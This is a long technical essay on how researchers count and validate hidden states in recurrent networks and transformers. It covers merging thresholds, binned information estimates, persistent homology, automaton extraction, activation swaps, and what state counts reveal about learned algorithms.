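In the recurrent network, overall contraction can't explain the falling count, because the mean distance between hidden states never fell during parity training.

The mean distance between vectors can rise even when states really merge. Vectors for sequences with the same parity can move closer together while the two parity groups move further apart, and the second change can outweigh the first in the average. The separate counts of agreeing and disagreeing pairs give more direct evidence of which vectors moved together.

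The recurrent threshold also makes accidental mergers much less likely. Even in the looser reading, it was 1% of the typical distance of a hidden state from the average. In a Gaussian cloud of 2,047 points in two dimensions, about 105 pairs would be that close by chance, and in a 100-dimensional cloud there would almost certainly be none. Van Rossem and Saxe found 103,460 merged pairs. Distance concentration would work against accidental mergers, because it leaves no pair anywhere near 1% of the typical distance apart.

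The case for real mergers is much weaker for the transformer. Van Rossem and Saxe report no plot of its mean distance, and the cutoff was large compared with the initial distances, so the count had to start at one. A plot showing the mean distance still rising while the attention count fell would rule out uniform contraction. If the two fell together, contraction of the whole cloud could explain some or all of the apparent merging.

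### The same problem in estimates of information

An earlier dispute in deep learning depended on a similar choice. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first gain information about their inputs and then discard some of it. They called this discarding compression and linked it to good generalisation. Van Rossem and Saxe note some similarity between those two phases and the growth and merging of states in their parity network.

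Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied a small tanh network with 4,096 equally likely inputs. They divided each unit's activation range into 30 equal bins and grouped activation vectors that fell in the same bin for every unit. They calculated the mutual information between the input and the binned vector, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

For a network without randomness, this equals the entropy of the binned vectors. The entropy is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits if every input falls into a different cell, and zero if all the inputs share one cell. Entropy also depends on how many inputs share each cell, but its maximum and minimum correspond to state counts of 4,096 and one.

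*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal et al., 2019) argues that the apparent compression came mainly from binning the outputs of tanh units. Its simplest example has a single unit that multiplies a random input by a weight and applies tanh. With a small weight, the outputs fall into a few bins near zero. A larger weight spreads them over more bins, so the measured information rises. With a very large weight, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so nearly all of them fall into two bins and the measured information drops to about one bit.

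Increasing one weight makes the measured information rise and then fall, even without training on a task. With ReLU in place of tanh, the information keeps rising because positive outputs have no upper limit. Likewise, the full tanh network compressed, but the hidden layers of the full ReLU network did not.

Saxe and colleagues also changed the bins while keeping the same tanh network and training procedure. When they spaced the bin edges evenly in each unit's input rather than its output, the bins became narrower near −1 and 1, and compression disappeared in most layers. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training because almost every input had its own cell, which is equivalent to counting all possible states at every epoch.

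The overall scale of the hidden activity can also affect information measures. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by a number c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged but makes the hidden activity c times smaller, so an information measure that assumes a fixed amount of noise gives a different result.

The parity network can be rescaled in the same way because its ReLU units preserve positive scaling. Multiplying its starting state, input weights and hidden biases by a positive number c and dividing its output weights by c makes every hidden state c times as long and leaves every output unchanged. A fixed threshold could then give one state or a separate state for every distinct vector, depending only on c. A threshold that scales with the vectors gives the same count for every c.

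### What the binned measure still detected

Binned estimates of mutual information depend on bin size, but they are still meaningful because their changes during training track how tightly the activation vectors cluster. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information in a tanh network without noise is constant for a finite set of distinct inputs, except at exceptional weights. The binned estimates can change only because the bins discard detail.

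Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated this by training a noisy tanh unit to distinguish the input 3 from −3, −1 and 1. As training increased the unit's weight, all four outputs moved apart, and then the three with the same label came together near one end of the tanh range. With little noise, the measured information rose and then dipped as those three outputs merged. With more noise, the three were indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rose as the outputs for the two labels separated.

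The noise level acts as a merging threshold. A coarse threshold can remove the falling phase, because the vectors that would later merge already count as one state. Changing the threshold can therefore affect whether the count rises or falls, as well as its size.

The count fails in the opposite way for their image classifier. They gave it 10,000 images of handwritten digits and used only two bins per unit. The entropy stayed close to ln 10,000 (9.21 nats) in every layer and at every epoch, so nearly every image had its own cell. One fully connected layer had 128 outputs, so even two very wide bins per unit gave about 3 × 10³⁸ possible cells, enough to separate almost all the images.

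Yet the vectors did form clusters in the two fully connected layers, where distances between images of the same digit had separated from distances between different digits after one epoch. The entropy of most individual units in the first of those layers also fell gradually during training. A transformer's count could likewise stay at the maximum number of states even when the distances between its vectors show groups.

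Adapting the bins to the activations can change the result again. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares bins of fixed size with bins that follow the distribution of activity. If a few units reach very high values, bins that span the whole range put most of the remaining activity into the first bin. In the networks tested, fixed bins consistently underestimated compression. Van Rossem and Saxe's transformer cutoff has a related weakness. It depends on the largest initial distance, so one outlying vector could raise the threshold for every other pair.

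Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided binning after the fact by restricting the network to 8-bit activations, which allow each unit at most 256 values. Two vectors in such a network are either identical or different, so the researchers could calculate the information exactly. They found compression in the output layer in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one showed compression with tanh, and none did with ReLU.

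Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original observation was not a binning artefact and that the critics were right that some networks don't compress. They found that networks with many units in each layer lost no information even at low precision. Each input still had its own vector in these layers, so exact matching would have given the maximum state count regardless of how the vectors were grouped.

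## How can a threshold be chosen and the resulting states checked?

A state count is easier to trust if it stays the same over a wide range of thresholds. A researcher can look for such a range by plotting the count against ε. For the six points on a line in the earlier example (0, 0.1, 0.2, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3), single linkage gives two states at every threshold above 0.2 and up to 4.8. The upper end of this range is 24 times the lower end, so two researchers could choose very different thresholds and still report the same groups.

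The ratio of the thresholds at the two ends of a plateau measures its width better than their difference, because multiplying every vector by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. The flat stretches at the smallest and largest thresholds don't qualify as plateaus, because any set of distinct vectors gives one state per vector at a small enough threshold and a single state at a large enough one.

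### Plateaus and persistent homology

Zero-dimensional persistent homology, a method from topology, lists the same information as the plot. Each vector starts as its own group at threshold zero. Groups join as the threshold rises, and the list contains the distance at which each join happens. For N vectors, these N − 1 distances are the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree. The six points give 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 4.8. A plateau in the plot appears as a large jump between neighbouring values in the sorted list.

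Small errors in the vectors can't destroy a wide plateau. If every vector moves by at most δ, each distance between two vectors changes by at most 2δ, and so does each value in the sorted list. A plateau between thresholds a and b therefore survives if b − a is greater than 4δ.

The one-dimensional version of the method tracks loops instead of groups, which helps identify a ring like the one Zhang and colleagues found in their transformer. For 96 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius R, the loop appears at a threshold of 0.065R, where the state count drops to one, and doesn't fill in until about 1.73R. A random cloud in many dimensions has no loop that lasts over such a wide range, so this test can distinguish a ring from a random cloud even though their state counts look alike.

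Choosing a threshold from a plateau works only if one threshold suits every group. Suppose one group is loose, with links of length 1 between its members, while two tight groups lie only 0.5 apart. Only a threshold above 1 holds the loose group together, but it also merges the two tight ones, so no threshold gives the right three groups. Conversely, a single vector far from all the others produces a long plateau at two states, even if the rest of the data have no groups. Listing the size of each group makes such a vector easy to spot.

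The plot can also have several plateaus. In the networks of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, the vectors in each cluster split again according to the path that led there, so a coarse threshold and a fine one could both give stable counts. The right count depends on whether the finer differences affect the output, which the plot doesn't show.

For recurrent networks, the theory of merging predicts that if all the merging pairs are well inside the merging region, the lower end of the plateau should eventually fall tenfold in each period of 4.6/λ, as the distances within those pairs do. However, agreeing pairs that don't merge settle at many different distances, which can make the count vary where it would otherwise be flat. Van Rossem and Saxe give a single cutoff for their parity network, so their counts don't show how wide its plateau is. For their transformer, a plot of the count against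 the threshold would show whether the attention count rose and fell on a plateau or on a steep slope between one state and all possible states.

### A threshold from saturation

A tanh network offers a more principled way to set the threshold. Merrill and Tsilivis consider the limit of complete saturation, in which every unit's output is −1 or 1, and treat the hidden states of this saturated network as the states to recover. They prove that two vectors must belong to the same saturated state if their cosine similarity is at least 1 − κ and

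√κ < √2 (1/√d − s)

Here d is the number of hidden units and s is the largest distance from either vector to its saturated version, with all vectors scaled to length one.

The proof uses the fact that two different saturated vectors are at least 2/√d apart, because each of their entries is 1/√d or −1/√d after scaling. Two vectors that are at most √(2κ) apart have saturated versions that are at most 2s + √(2κ) apart. If this sum is less than 2/√d, the saturated versions must be identical. Rearranging this condition gives the bound.

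The bound prevents false mergers, but it doesn't ensure that all vectors with the same saturated version will merge. Two such vectors can be up to 2s apart, so κ must also be greater than 2s² to ensure that they merge directly. The table gives both limits for 100 units.

| Distance s to the saturated vector | κ must be below | κ must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.0128 | 0.0008 |
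| 0.03 | 0.0098 | 0.0018 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | no safe value | 0.02 |

At s = 0.05 the two limits meet, and above that no value of κ guarantees the right groups. A single unsaturated unit can push s this high. If 99 of 100 units are fully saturated and the other has an output of 0.5, s is about 0.05. If that unit's output is zero, s is about 0.1 and no threshold is safe.

Merrill and Tsilivis's usual setting of κ = 0.01 is within the bound only if s is below about 0.029. They note that one could calculate κ from measured saturation, but in their experiments a very small κ followed by minimisation was enough. The saturation method also can't supply a threshold for van Rossem and Saxe's main parity network, because ReLU units have no upper limit to saturate at.

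### Why a strict threshold is safer for extracting an automaton

In practice, a threshold can work even when it is far outside the bound. Merrill and Tsilivis compared three settings on the second Tomita language, which consists of ab repeated any number of times.

| κ | Largest angle between merged vectors | Extracted automaton before minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | two states, accepts only the empty string |
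| 0.4 | 53° | correct and almost minimal |
| 0.01 | 8° | correct but highly redundant |

At κ = 0.4, the threshold is 20 times the largest value that the bound allows for a fully saturated network. Meeting the bound is sufficient for safe merging, and the bound assumes the worst case, in which two saturated states differ in a single unit. The states in this network were evidently much further apart than that.

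Minimisation removes the redundant states that a strict threshold leaves, and at κ = 0.01 it produced the correct two-state machine. But it can't undo the false mergers that a loose threshold causes, so starting with a strict threshold and then minimising is the better way to get a correct automaton.

With a strict threshold, the method needs enough strings to find the connections between states. Merrill and Tsilivis found that the minimised count generally fell as they added strings. For the seventh Tomita language, 135 strings were sometimes enough to find the correct automaton, but 500 were not always enough. A count should therefore be stable when either the number of strings or the threshold changes.

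Minimising doesn't help someone who wants to follow merging inside the network, because the raw count that this requires still depends on ε.

### Choosing the number of states by behaviour

Another approach is to use the coarsest grouping that still reproduces the network's answers. Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues did this with k-means in *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). For each number of clusters K, they built an automaton and compared its answers with the network's on a validation set. They kept the smallest K that gave more than 99% agreement and then minimised the resulting automaton.

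The method recovered two small binary languages exactly. For a simplified grammar of English parts of speech, the automaton was 99.6% accurate, but it accepted sentences such as "The the boy stands". Cohen and colleagues treat this as an error that the network had learned. It could also have come from the extraction, since an automaton that has to match only 99% of the network's answers can make mistakes that the network does not. Running the network on the sentence would show whether it makes the same error.

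An automaton can meet a 99% agreement requirement and still lack a state if few of the test strings depend on that state. For example, if a network accepts only one string in 200, an automaton with a single state that rejects everything agrees with it 99.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing accepted and rejected strings, but an automaton can still miss a state that matters for only a few strings in either group.

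Reporting the two kinds of error separately makes such failures easier to see. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) do this in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which extends Merrill and Tsilivis's method to real-valued inputs. They count strings that the automaton accepts and the network rejects, which suggest that the grouping is too coarse, and strings that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, which can mean that the sample was too small. In their corrected results, both error rates are zero on all seven Tomita languages and on real-valued versions of them. The researcher still sets the method's distance threshold by hand, but can use these error rates to check it.

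Cohen and colleagues also checked whether hidden states in the same cluster led to different clusters after the same symbol. They found no such conflicts in any experiment.

The smallest K that passes a behavioural test is an estimate of how many states are needed to imitate the network, which may itself have more. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the language of binary strings ending in 100, the hidden states formed five visible clusters, although four states are enough for the task.

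### Splitting states only when the outputs differ

One can also start with all the hidden vectors in a single state and split it only when the network's outputs require it, instead of merging vectors that are close. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, combine this idea with L*, which builds an automaton from a model's outputs on chosen strings. They compare the automaton built by L* with a division of the hidden space into regions, and use the network's outputs to settle any disagreement.

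In the three-zeros task, for example, suppose the hidden states after 0 and 1 lie in the same region, but the proposed automaton puts the two sequences in different states. Some continuation, such as 00, must separate those states, so the procedure runs the network on 000 and 100. If the network rejects 000 and accepts 100, the two sequences need different states, and a classifier divides the region in two. If the network's output differs from the automaton's on either string, that string becomes a counterexample, and L* revises the automaton.

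Each split adds one region, and each state in the final automaton corresponds to a difference in the network's answers on actual strings. The method thus applies the Nerode relation to the function the network computes and uses no distance threshold. In practice, it still has two settings, the fineness of the first split and a time limit. The first split has to be much finer than the later ones, because the procedure may otherwise stop at a very small, wrong automaton. Weiss and colleagues made this split along the ten dimensions with the largest gaps.

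The method recovered all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each. In a harder test with 54 networks trained on random languages, it produced an automaton for exactly the target language in 36 cases. Dividing each hidden unit's range into two equal parts did much worse on a comparable set of networks, often producing more than 60,000 states and failing to finish within 1,000 seconds.

The number of states is less meaningful when no small automaton describes the network. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their method found strings that the network wrongly accepted, including "25.net". After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, but the automaton's accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of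 time. The count of 134 reflects where the search stopped, and a longer time limit would probably have given a different count.

The search can also stop too early. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions can agree without either matching the network, and in one case the method returned a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly. The extracted automaton therefore still needs to be tested on new strings.

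### Merging what noise would confuse

A threshold could also be based on the level of noise. If random disturbances would make two hidden states hard to tell apart, the network can't reliably use the difference between them. In a related remark made in passing, Cohen and colleagues suggest that treating many vectors as one state might make a model less sensitive to noise.

The calculation is simple for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. Suppose two vectors are a distance δ apart, and an observer has to guess which of them produced a noisy reading. The best possible guess is wrong with probability

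Φ(−δ/2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The error rate is 5% when δ is about 3.3σ. A researcher who accepts that level of confusion would use 3.3σ as the threshold.

This threshold applies to the vectors without noise. Two noisy recordings of the same state will be about σ√(2d) apart, or 14σ with 100 units, so a threshold of 3.3σ would count every recording as a separate state. Averaging several recordings of each input before comparing them reduces the problem.

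Choosing the noise is harder, because most trained networks are deterministic. Rounding error at 32-bit precision is roughly one part in ten million, so it would merge almost no states. A researcher could instead add noise to the hidden state after each symbol and increase it until the network's accuracy drops. The largest σ that doesn't reduce accuracy would grow in proportion to the hidden states, so rescaling the network would not change the count.

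This test is also biased towards merging redundant states, because noise usually harms accuracy when it pushes a hidden state across a boundary between different answers, and redundant states have no such boundary between them. If the redundant states are close together and the states with different outputs are far apart, the harmless noise can be large enough to merge all the redundant ones. The count then approaches the number of states the task needs, as it does with the behavioural methods. Equal noise in every direction can also overstate the threshold if the network relies on a small difference along one direction.

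### An effective number of states

Some of the sensitivity to ε comes from counting a lone vector as a full state. An effective number of states gives less weight to rare ones. If a fraction pᵢ of the inputs falls into state i, the entropy of the distribution is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the effective number is 2ᴴ. When K states are equally common, 2ᴴ is exactly K. Suppose 1,000 vectors form two groups of 495 and ten strays. The ordinary count is 12, while the effective number is about 2.1.

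Rare states can be essential, however. In the three-zeros task, about 98% of random 50-symbol strings contain three zeros in a row and end in the rejecting state. If a researcher records only the final hidden state of each string, the effective number of states is about 1.1, although the task needs four. The measure depends on how often the test inputs lead to each state, so a researcher who uses it needs a clear reason for choosing that mix of inputs.

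More importantly, entropy doesn't remove the need for a threshold or some other rule that decides which vectors belong together.

The choice of rule matters even when each unit has only two values. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, measured information in the 20 hidden units of a network that recognises handwritten digits. In earlier work they had split each unit's outputs at the median, which puts half the images on each side and so always gives the maximum entropy of one bit. Here they used k-means with two clusters instead, because they found the assumption of maximum entropy inappropriate for most units.

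Suppose a unit's output is near −0.9 for 90% of images and near 0.9 for the rest. K-means finds the two groups and gives an entropy of 0.47 bits, or 1.4 effective values. A threshold at the median splits the larger group and gives 2 effective values.

The number of samples is another limit. Twenty units with two values each have 1,048,576 possible combinations, but Hintze and Adami had 60,000 training images. The measured entropy of the whole layer therefore can't exceed log₂ 60,000, about 15.9 bits, even if the true value is close to 20. They argue that this causes little error for their purpose because they measured information about just ten digit classes. That argument doesn't apply to an effective number of states for the whole layer, which can come out too low when there are too few samples.

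### Training the network with discrete codes

A more drastic solution is to build the discretisation into the network. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman trained transformers that replace each activation vector with a combination of a few vectors (codes) from a learned list (the codebook). Two inputs share a state at a given layer if they activate exactly the same codes, so no distance threshold is needed.

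The test used sequences from a finite-state machine whose states have two-digit names. The network receives the digits separately, so it has to infer the current state, predict the next one and output its name one digit at a time. With a single active code in each attention codebook, the network performed about as well as an ordinary one. When codebooks were also added to the feed-forward layers, with four active codes in each codebook, next-token accuracy hardly changed, from 46.4% to 46.0%, but accuracy on the machine's states fell from 96.8% to 76.3%.

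The researchers also tested the codes' meaning directly by replacing the feed-forward codes for one state with those for another. The output distribution shifted almost entirely to the new state. This is stronger evidence than a count because it connects the groups to what the network does.

But a small codebook can still allow many states. If a layer activates four codes out of 2,000, there are about 660 billion possible combinations, enough to give every input its own. The result also describes a network that its designers forced to use discrete codes, so it can't show whether an ordinary network merges its states without that constraint, which was the question in the parity experiment.

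### Testing groups against known hidden states

Whatever method produces the groups, they need a test that wasn't used to choose them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides one for small transformers. The training sequences come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. The process has four states and six symbols, and the researcher knows the exact probability of every transition.

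X trained 15 two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, five at each of three difficulty levels. In the easy case, three of the four hidden states each produce a characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard case, no state produces any symbol more than 25% of the time, so the sequence gives little evidence about the current state. All 15 networks came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible prediction.

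K-means then sorted the activations into four clusters, and X matched each cluster to a hidden state using the true labels. X applied these fixed clusters to new sequences and calculated how often each cluster followed another. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and recovered transition probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Difficulty | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
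|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy case, an untrained network with random weights does almost as well as the trained one. This is probably because its activations still reflect the most recent symbol, which usually identifies the hidden state in this case, so its clusters follow the true transitions even though it has learned nothing. Without the untrained column, the easy case would look like the clearest success, because the trained network's error is less than a third of the error with shuffled labels.

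The medium case provides better evidence of learning. The trained networks beat the untrained ones with all five random seeds, by 0.049 on average. In the hard case, the recovered transitions are no better than those from random labels, although the networks predict almost perfectly.

A network can predict well without forming one cluster for each of the four hidden states. Even in the easy case, the best possible observer can identify the current hidden state only about 56% of the time. A good predictor should instead track how likely each state is, and those probabilities can vary continuously.

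X gave k-means the correct number of clusters, which further limits what the experiment shows about state counting. It tests whether four groups behave like the four states, but not whether a researcher could have discovered that there were four.

### Swapping activations

X also tested whether the groups matter to the network's output by replacing the activation at one position in a sequence with an activation from another sequence. If a group works as a state, a replacement from the same group should change the prediction much less than one from a different group.

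| Difficulty | Change with a donor from the same group | Change with a donor from a different group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The gap shrinks as the symbols become less informative, but it remains positive for all five seeds in the hard case. Part of the decline is unavoidable because the hidden states produce similar symbols in that case, so even a perfect swap could change the prediction only slightly.

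In a second test, X replaced an activation with the average of a cluster and compared the output with the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state. In the easy case, the correct average reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while the wrong average raised it to 0.938. In the hard case, the correct and wrong averages gave almost the same error (0.0223 and 0.0228). An average can also be an activation that the network never produces, a problem that swapping real activations avoids.

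How much a swap can show depends on where it is made. X's label for the activations suggests that they come from the output of the second and last layer. If so, replacing one replaces the prediction at that position with the donor's, and no later layer or position uses the new vector. The test then shows that members of a group lead to similar current predictions, but not that they would lead to similar predictions after further symbols, which is also required for them to count as one state of an automaton.

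In a recurrent network, a researcher could run the full test by replacing the hidden state after one sequence with that of another from the same group, feeding in the same continuation and checking every later output. In van Rossem and Saxe's transformer, one could swap the attention patterns of two subtraction problems and see whether the answers change. Both tests also need swaps between groups for comparison. If those swaps don't change the outputs either, the network doesn't depend on the differences that separate the groups.

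### What to report with a state count

A reader can judge a state count only with some information about how it was made and tested. The following seven items cover the main weaknesses:

- The full curve of the count against the threshold, from the maximum count down to one, at several points in training.
- The merge rule, with the distance measure, the number of inputs and the order of processing if it affects the result.
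- A control for scale, such as the mean distance between vectors over time and a second count with a threshold that grows and shrinks with it.
- The same count for an untrained network with the same architecture.
- Results from several training runs with different random seeds, shown separately as well as averaged.
- Agreement with the network on new inputs, with false acceptances and false rejections listed separately where the task has yes-or-no answers.
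- An intervention that swaps activations within and between groups, at a point where the network still has computation left to do.

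## What does the number of states say about the learned algorithm?

A count that passes these checks supports its strongest conclusion when the states of a recurrent network are closed under every input symbol. This requires all the vectors grouped into one state to give the same output, and each symbol to take all of them to the same next state. A finite table of outputs and transitions then gives the network's answers to infinitely many sequences, more than any amount of testing could cover. If those answers are correct, minimising the table gives a number of states that depends only on the task.

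This argument is exact if merged vectors are identical. Real groups have some width, so they need a further condition. Pick one vector to represent each group, and suppose that each symbol takes a representative to within ε of the next group's representative. Suppose also that the network's update multiplies the distance between nearby vectors by at most c. If eₜ is the distance between the hidden state after t symbols and the representative that the automaton predicts, then

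eₜ₊₁ ≤ c·eₜ + ε

If c is below 1 and the network starts at a representative, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − c). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.9, that limit is 0.1 for sequences of any length. The automaton is then right about every sequence, as long as all vectors within 0.1 of a representative give that state's output. If c is 1, the bound grows by 0.01 with each symbol and reaches 100 after 10,000 symbols, which is too large to guarantee the right output on long sequences. Van Rossem and Saxe's claim about sequences of all lengths needs this kind of support because they merged vectors within a threshold, but they did not measure c.

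Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network is equivalent to a given weighted automaton, such as one extracted from it. Their proof applies to networks that assign a weight to every string and calculate with unlimited precision. A researcher can still prove equivalence for a particular network, for instance by establishing the bound above.

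### Groups, extracted states and minimal states

Even when an automaton has been proven correct, it can be unclear what its size means, partly because "number of states" can refer to groups of vectors, states of the extracted automaton or states of the minimal automaton. The number of groups includes redundant states, so a parity network that also counted its input symbols modulo 100 could have 200 groups even though its minimal automaton has two states.

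The extracted automaton can also have fewer states than there are groups. Suppose the symbol 1 takes 90 vectors of a group to group A and the other 10 to group B. A method that keeps only the most frequent transition discards the one to B. If no other transition leads to B, the automaton has no state for B, even though the network visits it.

Groups of hidden states can also be coarser than the minimal automaton's states. Michalenko and colleagues found this when they decoded hidden states into "superstates". In one of their examples, the network had merged two of the minimal automaton's six states, each of which tracks a run of the digits 4 to 6. An automaton with such merged states accepts every string in the language and usually some others. Nonlinear decoders recovered the original states no better than linear ones, so the result probably isn't due to an overly simple decoder.

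The size of a task's minimal automaton therefore doesn't show what a particular network has learned. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent is rewarded for good outcomes but not told the right answers. The agent chose about half the symbols that a hidden automaton read, and the rest were random. The agent received a reward only if the automaton finished in an accepting state. Allchin then used a linear classifier to test whether the automaton's current state could be read from the agent's activations.

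Allchin's held-out set included 103 automata in which no symbol merges two states, as in parity. The classifier failed to recover the state well enough for 86 of them. A recurrent network could represent the states of the main test tasks perfectly when it was trained on the correct states, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the failures on those tasks. Most agents that failed the state test also earned little reward. Agents that did well without encoding the state were rare in these experiments, but a researcher can't assume that a network has a task's states just because the task requires them.

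### States and description length

An automaton with few states can still follow a complex rule. One measure of a rule's complexity is the length of its shortest description. A complete table for an automaton with n states and s input symbols lists the next state for each combination of state and symbol, which takes n·s·log₂ n bits, and also lists the output of each state. With 1,024 states, two symbols and yes-or-no outputs, the table takes 1,024 × 2 × 10 + 1,024 = 21,504 bits.

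Part of this table records only the arbitrary numbering of the states. Even the best encoding still needs more than 12,000 bits for most automata of this size, because there are too few shorter descriptions to cover them. Some automata of this size, though, have very short descriptions.

| Task | States | Input symbols | Bits in the full table | A shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random automaton | 1,024 | 2 | 21,504 | more than 12,000 bits |
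| Is the number of ones divisible by 1,024? | 1,024 | 2 | 21,504 | add 1 modulo 1,024 for each one |
| Report ten switches, each symbol flipping one | 1,024 | 10 | 112,640 | ten two-state machines |
| Has the text contained an odd number of words from an arbitrary list? | 2 | 50,000 | 100,002 | about 50,000 bits for most lists |

The word-list task needs only two states, but its description is longer than that of a typical automaton with 1,024 states. The difficulty is deciding which words change the state, which a state count does not measure.

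The ten switches illustrate the opposite problem. A network could store each switch along its own direction and update it independently. Counting whole vectors would give 1,024 states, because the possibilities for independent parts multiply. An eleventh switch would double the count, although the network would need only one more two-state part. The base-2 logarithm of the minimal count is therefore often easier to interpret, because it is the number of bits the machine must remember between symbols. It is ten for each of the tasks with 1,024 states.

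An automaton with fewer states can have a longer description than one that memorises every sequence. The prefix tree for binary sequences of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states, but its shape is fixed, so describing it takes only 2,047 output bits. A typical random automaton with half as many states has a description about six times as long. Researchers could tell that the parity network's rule became simpler when its state count fell, because they already knew that parity has a two-state solution. For an unfamiliar task, a fall in the count alone would not establish that the rule had become simpler.

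### Small transformers and enormous automata

An automaton can also differ greatly in size from the network that implements it. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) starts from a bound for recurrent networks. If a network has D hidden units and stores each as k bits, its hidden state can take at most 2^(kD) values, so an automaton with 2^(kD) states can represent the network exactly.

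Every recurrent network on a real computer stores its state in a finite number of bits, so it is a finite automaton even if it has learned nothing. If the parity network's 100 units use 32-bit numbers, it can have at most 2³²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁶³, states. An automaton is informative about the learned algorithm only if it has far fewer states than this.

The gap between network size and number of states is larger for transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that transformers of modest size can recognize some languages that require automata with a doubly exponential number of states. Their simplest illustration is a string that lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a marker after each. At every marker, the transformer attends to the previous marker and uses the same small check to confirm that the number has increased by one.

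The full construction arranges much longer strings into rows. At each position, the transformer checks that the entry is consistent with the one in the same column of the previous row. The rows record the steps of a counter with 2ⁿ binary digits, so the shortest string that passes every check has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. The transformer's size grows only polynomially in n.

If an automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because a longer path visits some state twice and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter accepted string. An automaton for the same language therefore needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is over four billion when n is 5. By the 2^(kD) bound, a recurrent network for the language needs more than 2ⁿ bits of hidden state, which is over a million when n is 20.

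The transformer can be so small because it can reread the string, whereas an automaton has to store everything it will need later in its current state. A large automaton may therefore mean that a task is awkward to do in one pass, even if a transformer has a simple way to do it.

The same theory shows that these transformers can't solve parity at every length, although parity needs only two states. The model that Bergsträßer and colleagues study recognises only star-free languages, and parity isn't one. Ranking the two tasks by number of states therefore gives the wrong order of difficulty for this type of transformer.

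These results concern which networks exist, and training may not find them. The proofs also use unique hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other position. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the corresponding question for ordinary attention to future work. They prove that deciding whether two of their transformers recognise the same language is intractable in the worst case, whereas the same problem for deterministic automata can be solved in polynomial time.

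### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can have the same state count at the points a researcher measures and still calculate differently between those points. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. One network had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so it mixed the two input numbers in the same proportions for every problem.

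Both networks placed the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a is at (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. A strict enough threshold gives 59 states for these input vectors in both networks. A network that answers every problem correctly also gives 59 different answers.

The network with ordinary attention adds the two angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. It relies on identities such as

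cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and needs to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The network with constant attention follows what they call the Pizza algorithm. It starts with the midpoint between the two positions:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. The network identifies the line, and for this it needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. It converts the midpoint into

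|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))

The direction of this vector gives the answer, and its length depends on the difference between the two numbers. The vector in the Clock algorithm has the same direction, but its length is constant.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the networks by their outputs and gradients, without counting states. The score for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network but not in the network with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how a small change to each input would affect the output. The effects of the two inputs had an average similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other.

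Counting distinct vectors midway through the calculation would distinguish the idealised algorithms. With a single circle, the Clock has 59 vectors, one for each answer, while the Pizza has 1,770, because the vectors for each answer have 30 different lengths. But single-linkage clustering would not group the Pizza's vectors by answer at any threshold. On a circle of radius 1, connecting all the vectors for one answer requires a threshold above 0.053, which would also merge vectors for different answers near the centre, where the shortest vectors for neighbouring answers are about 0.003 apart.

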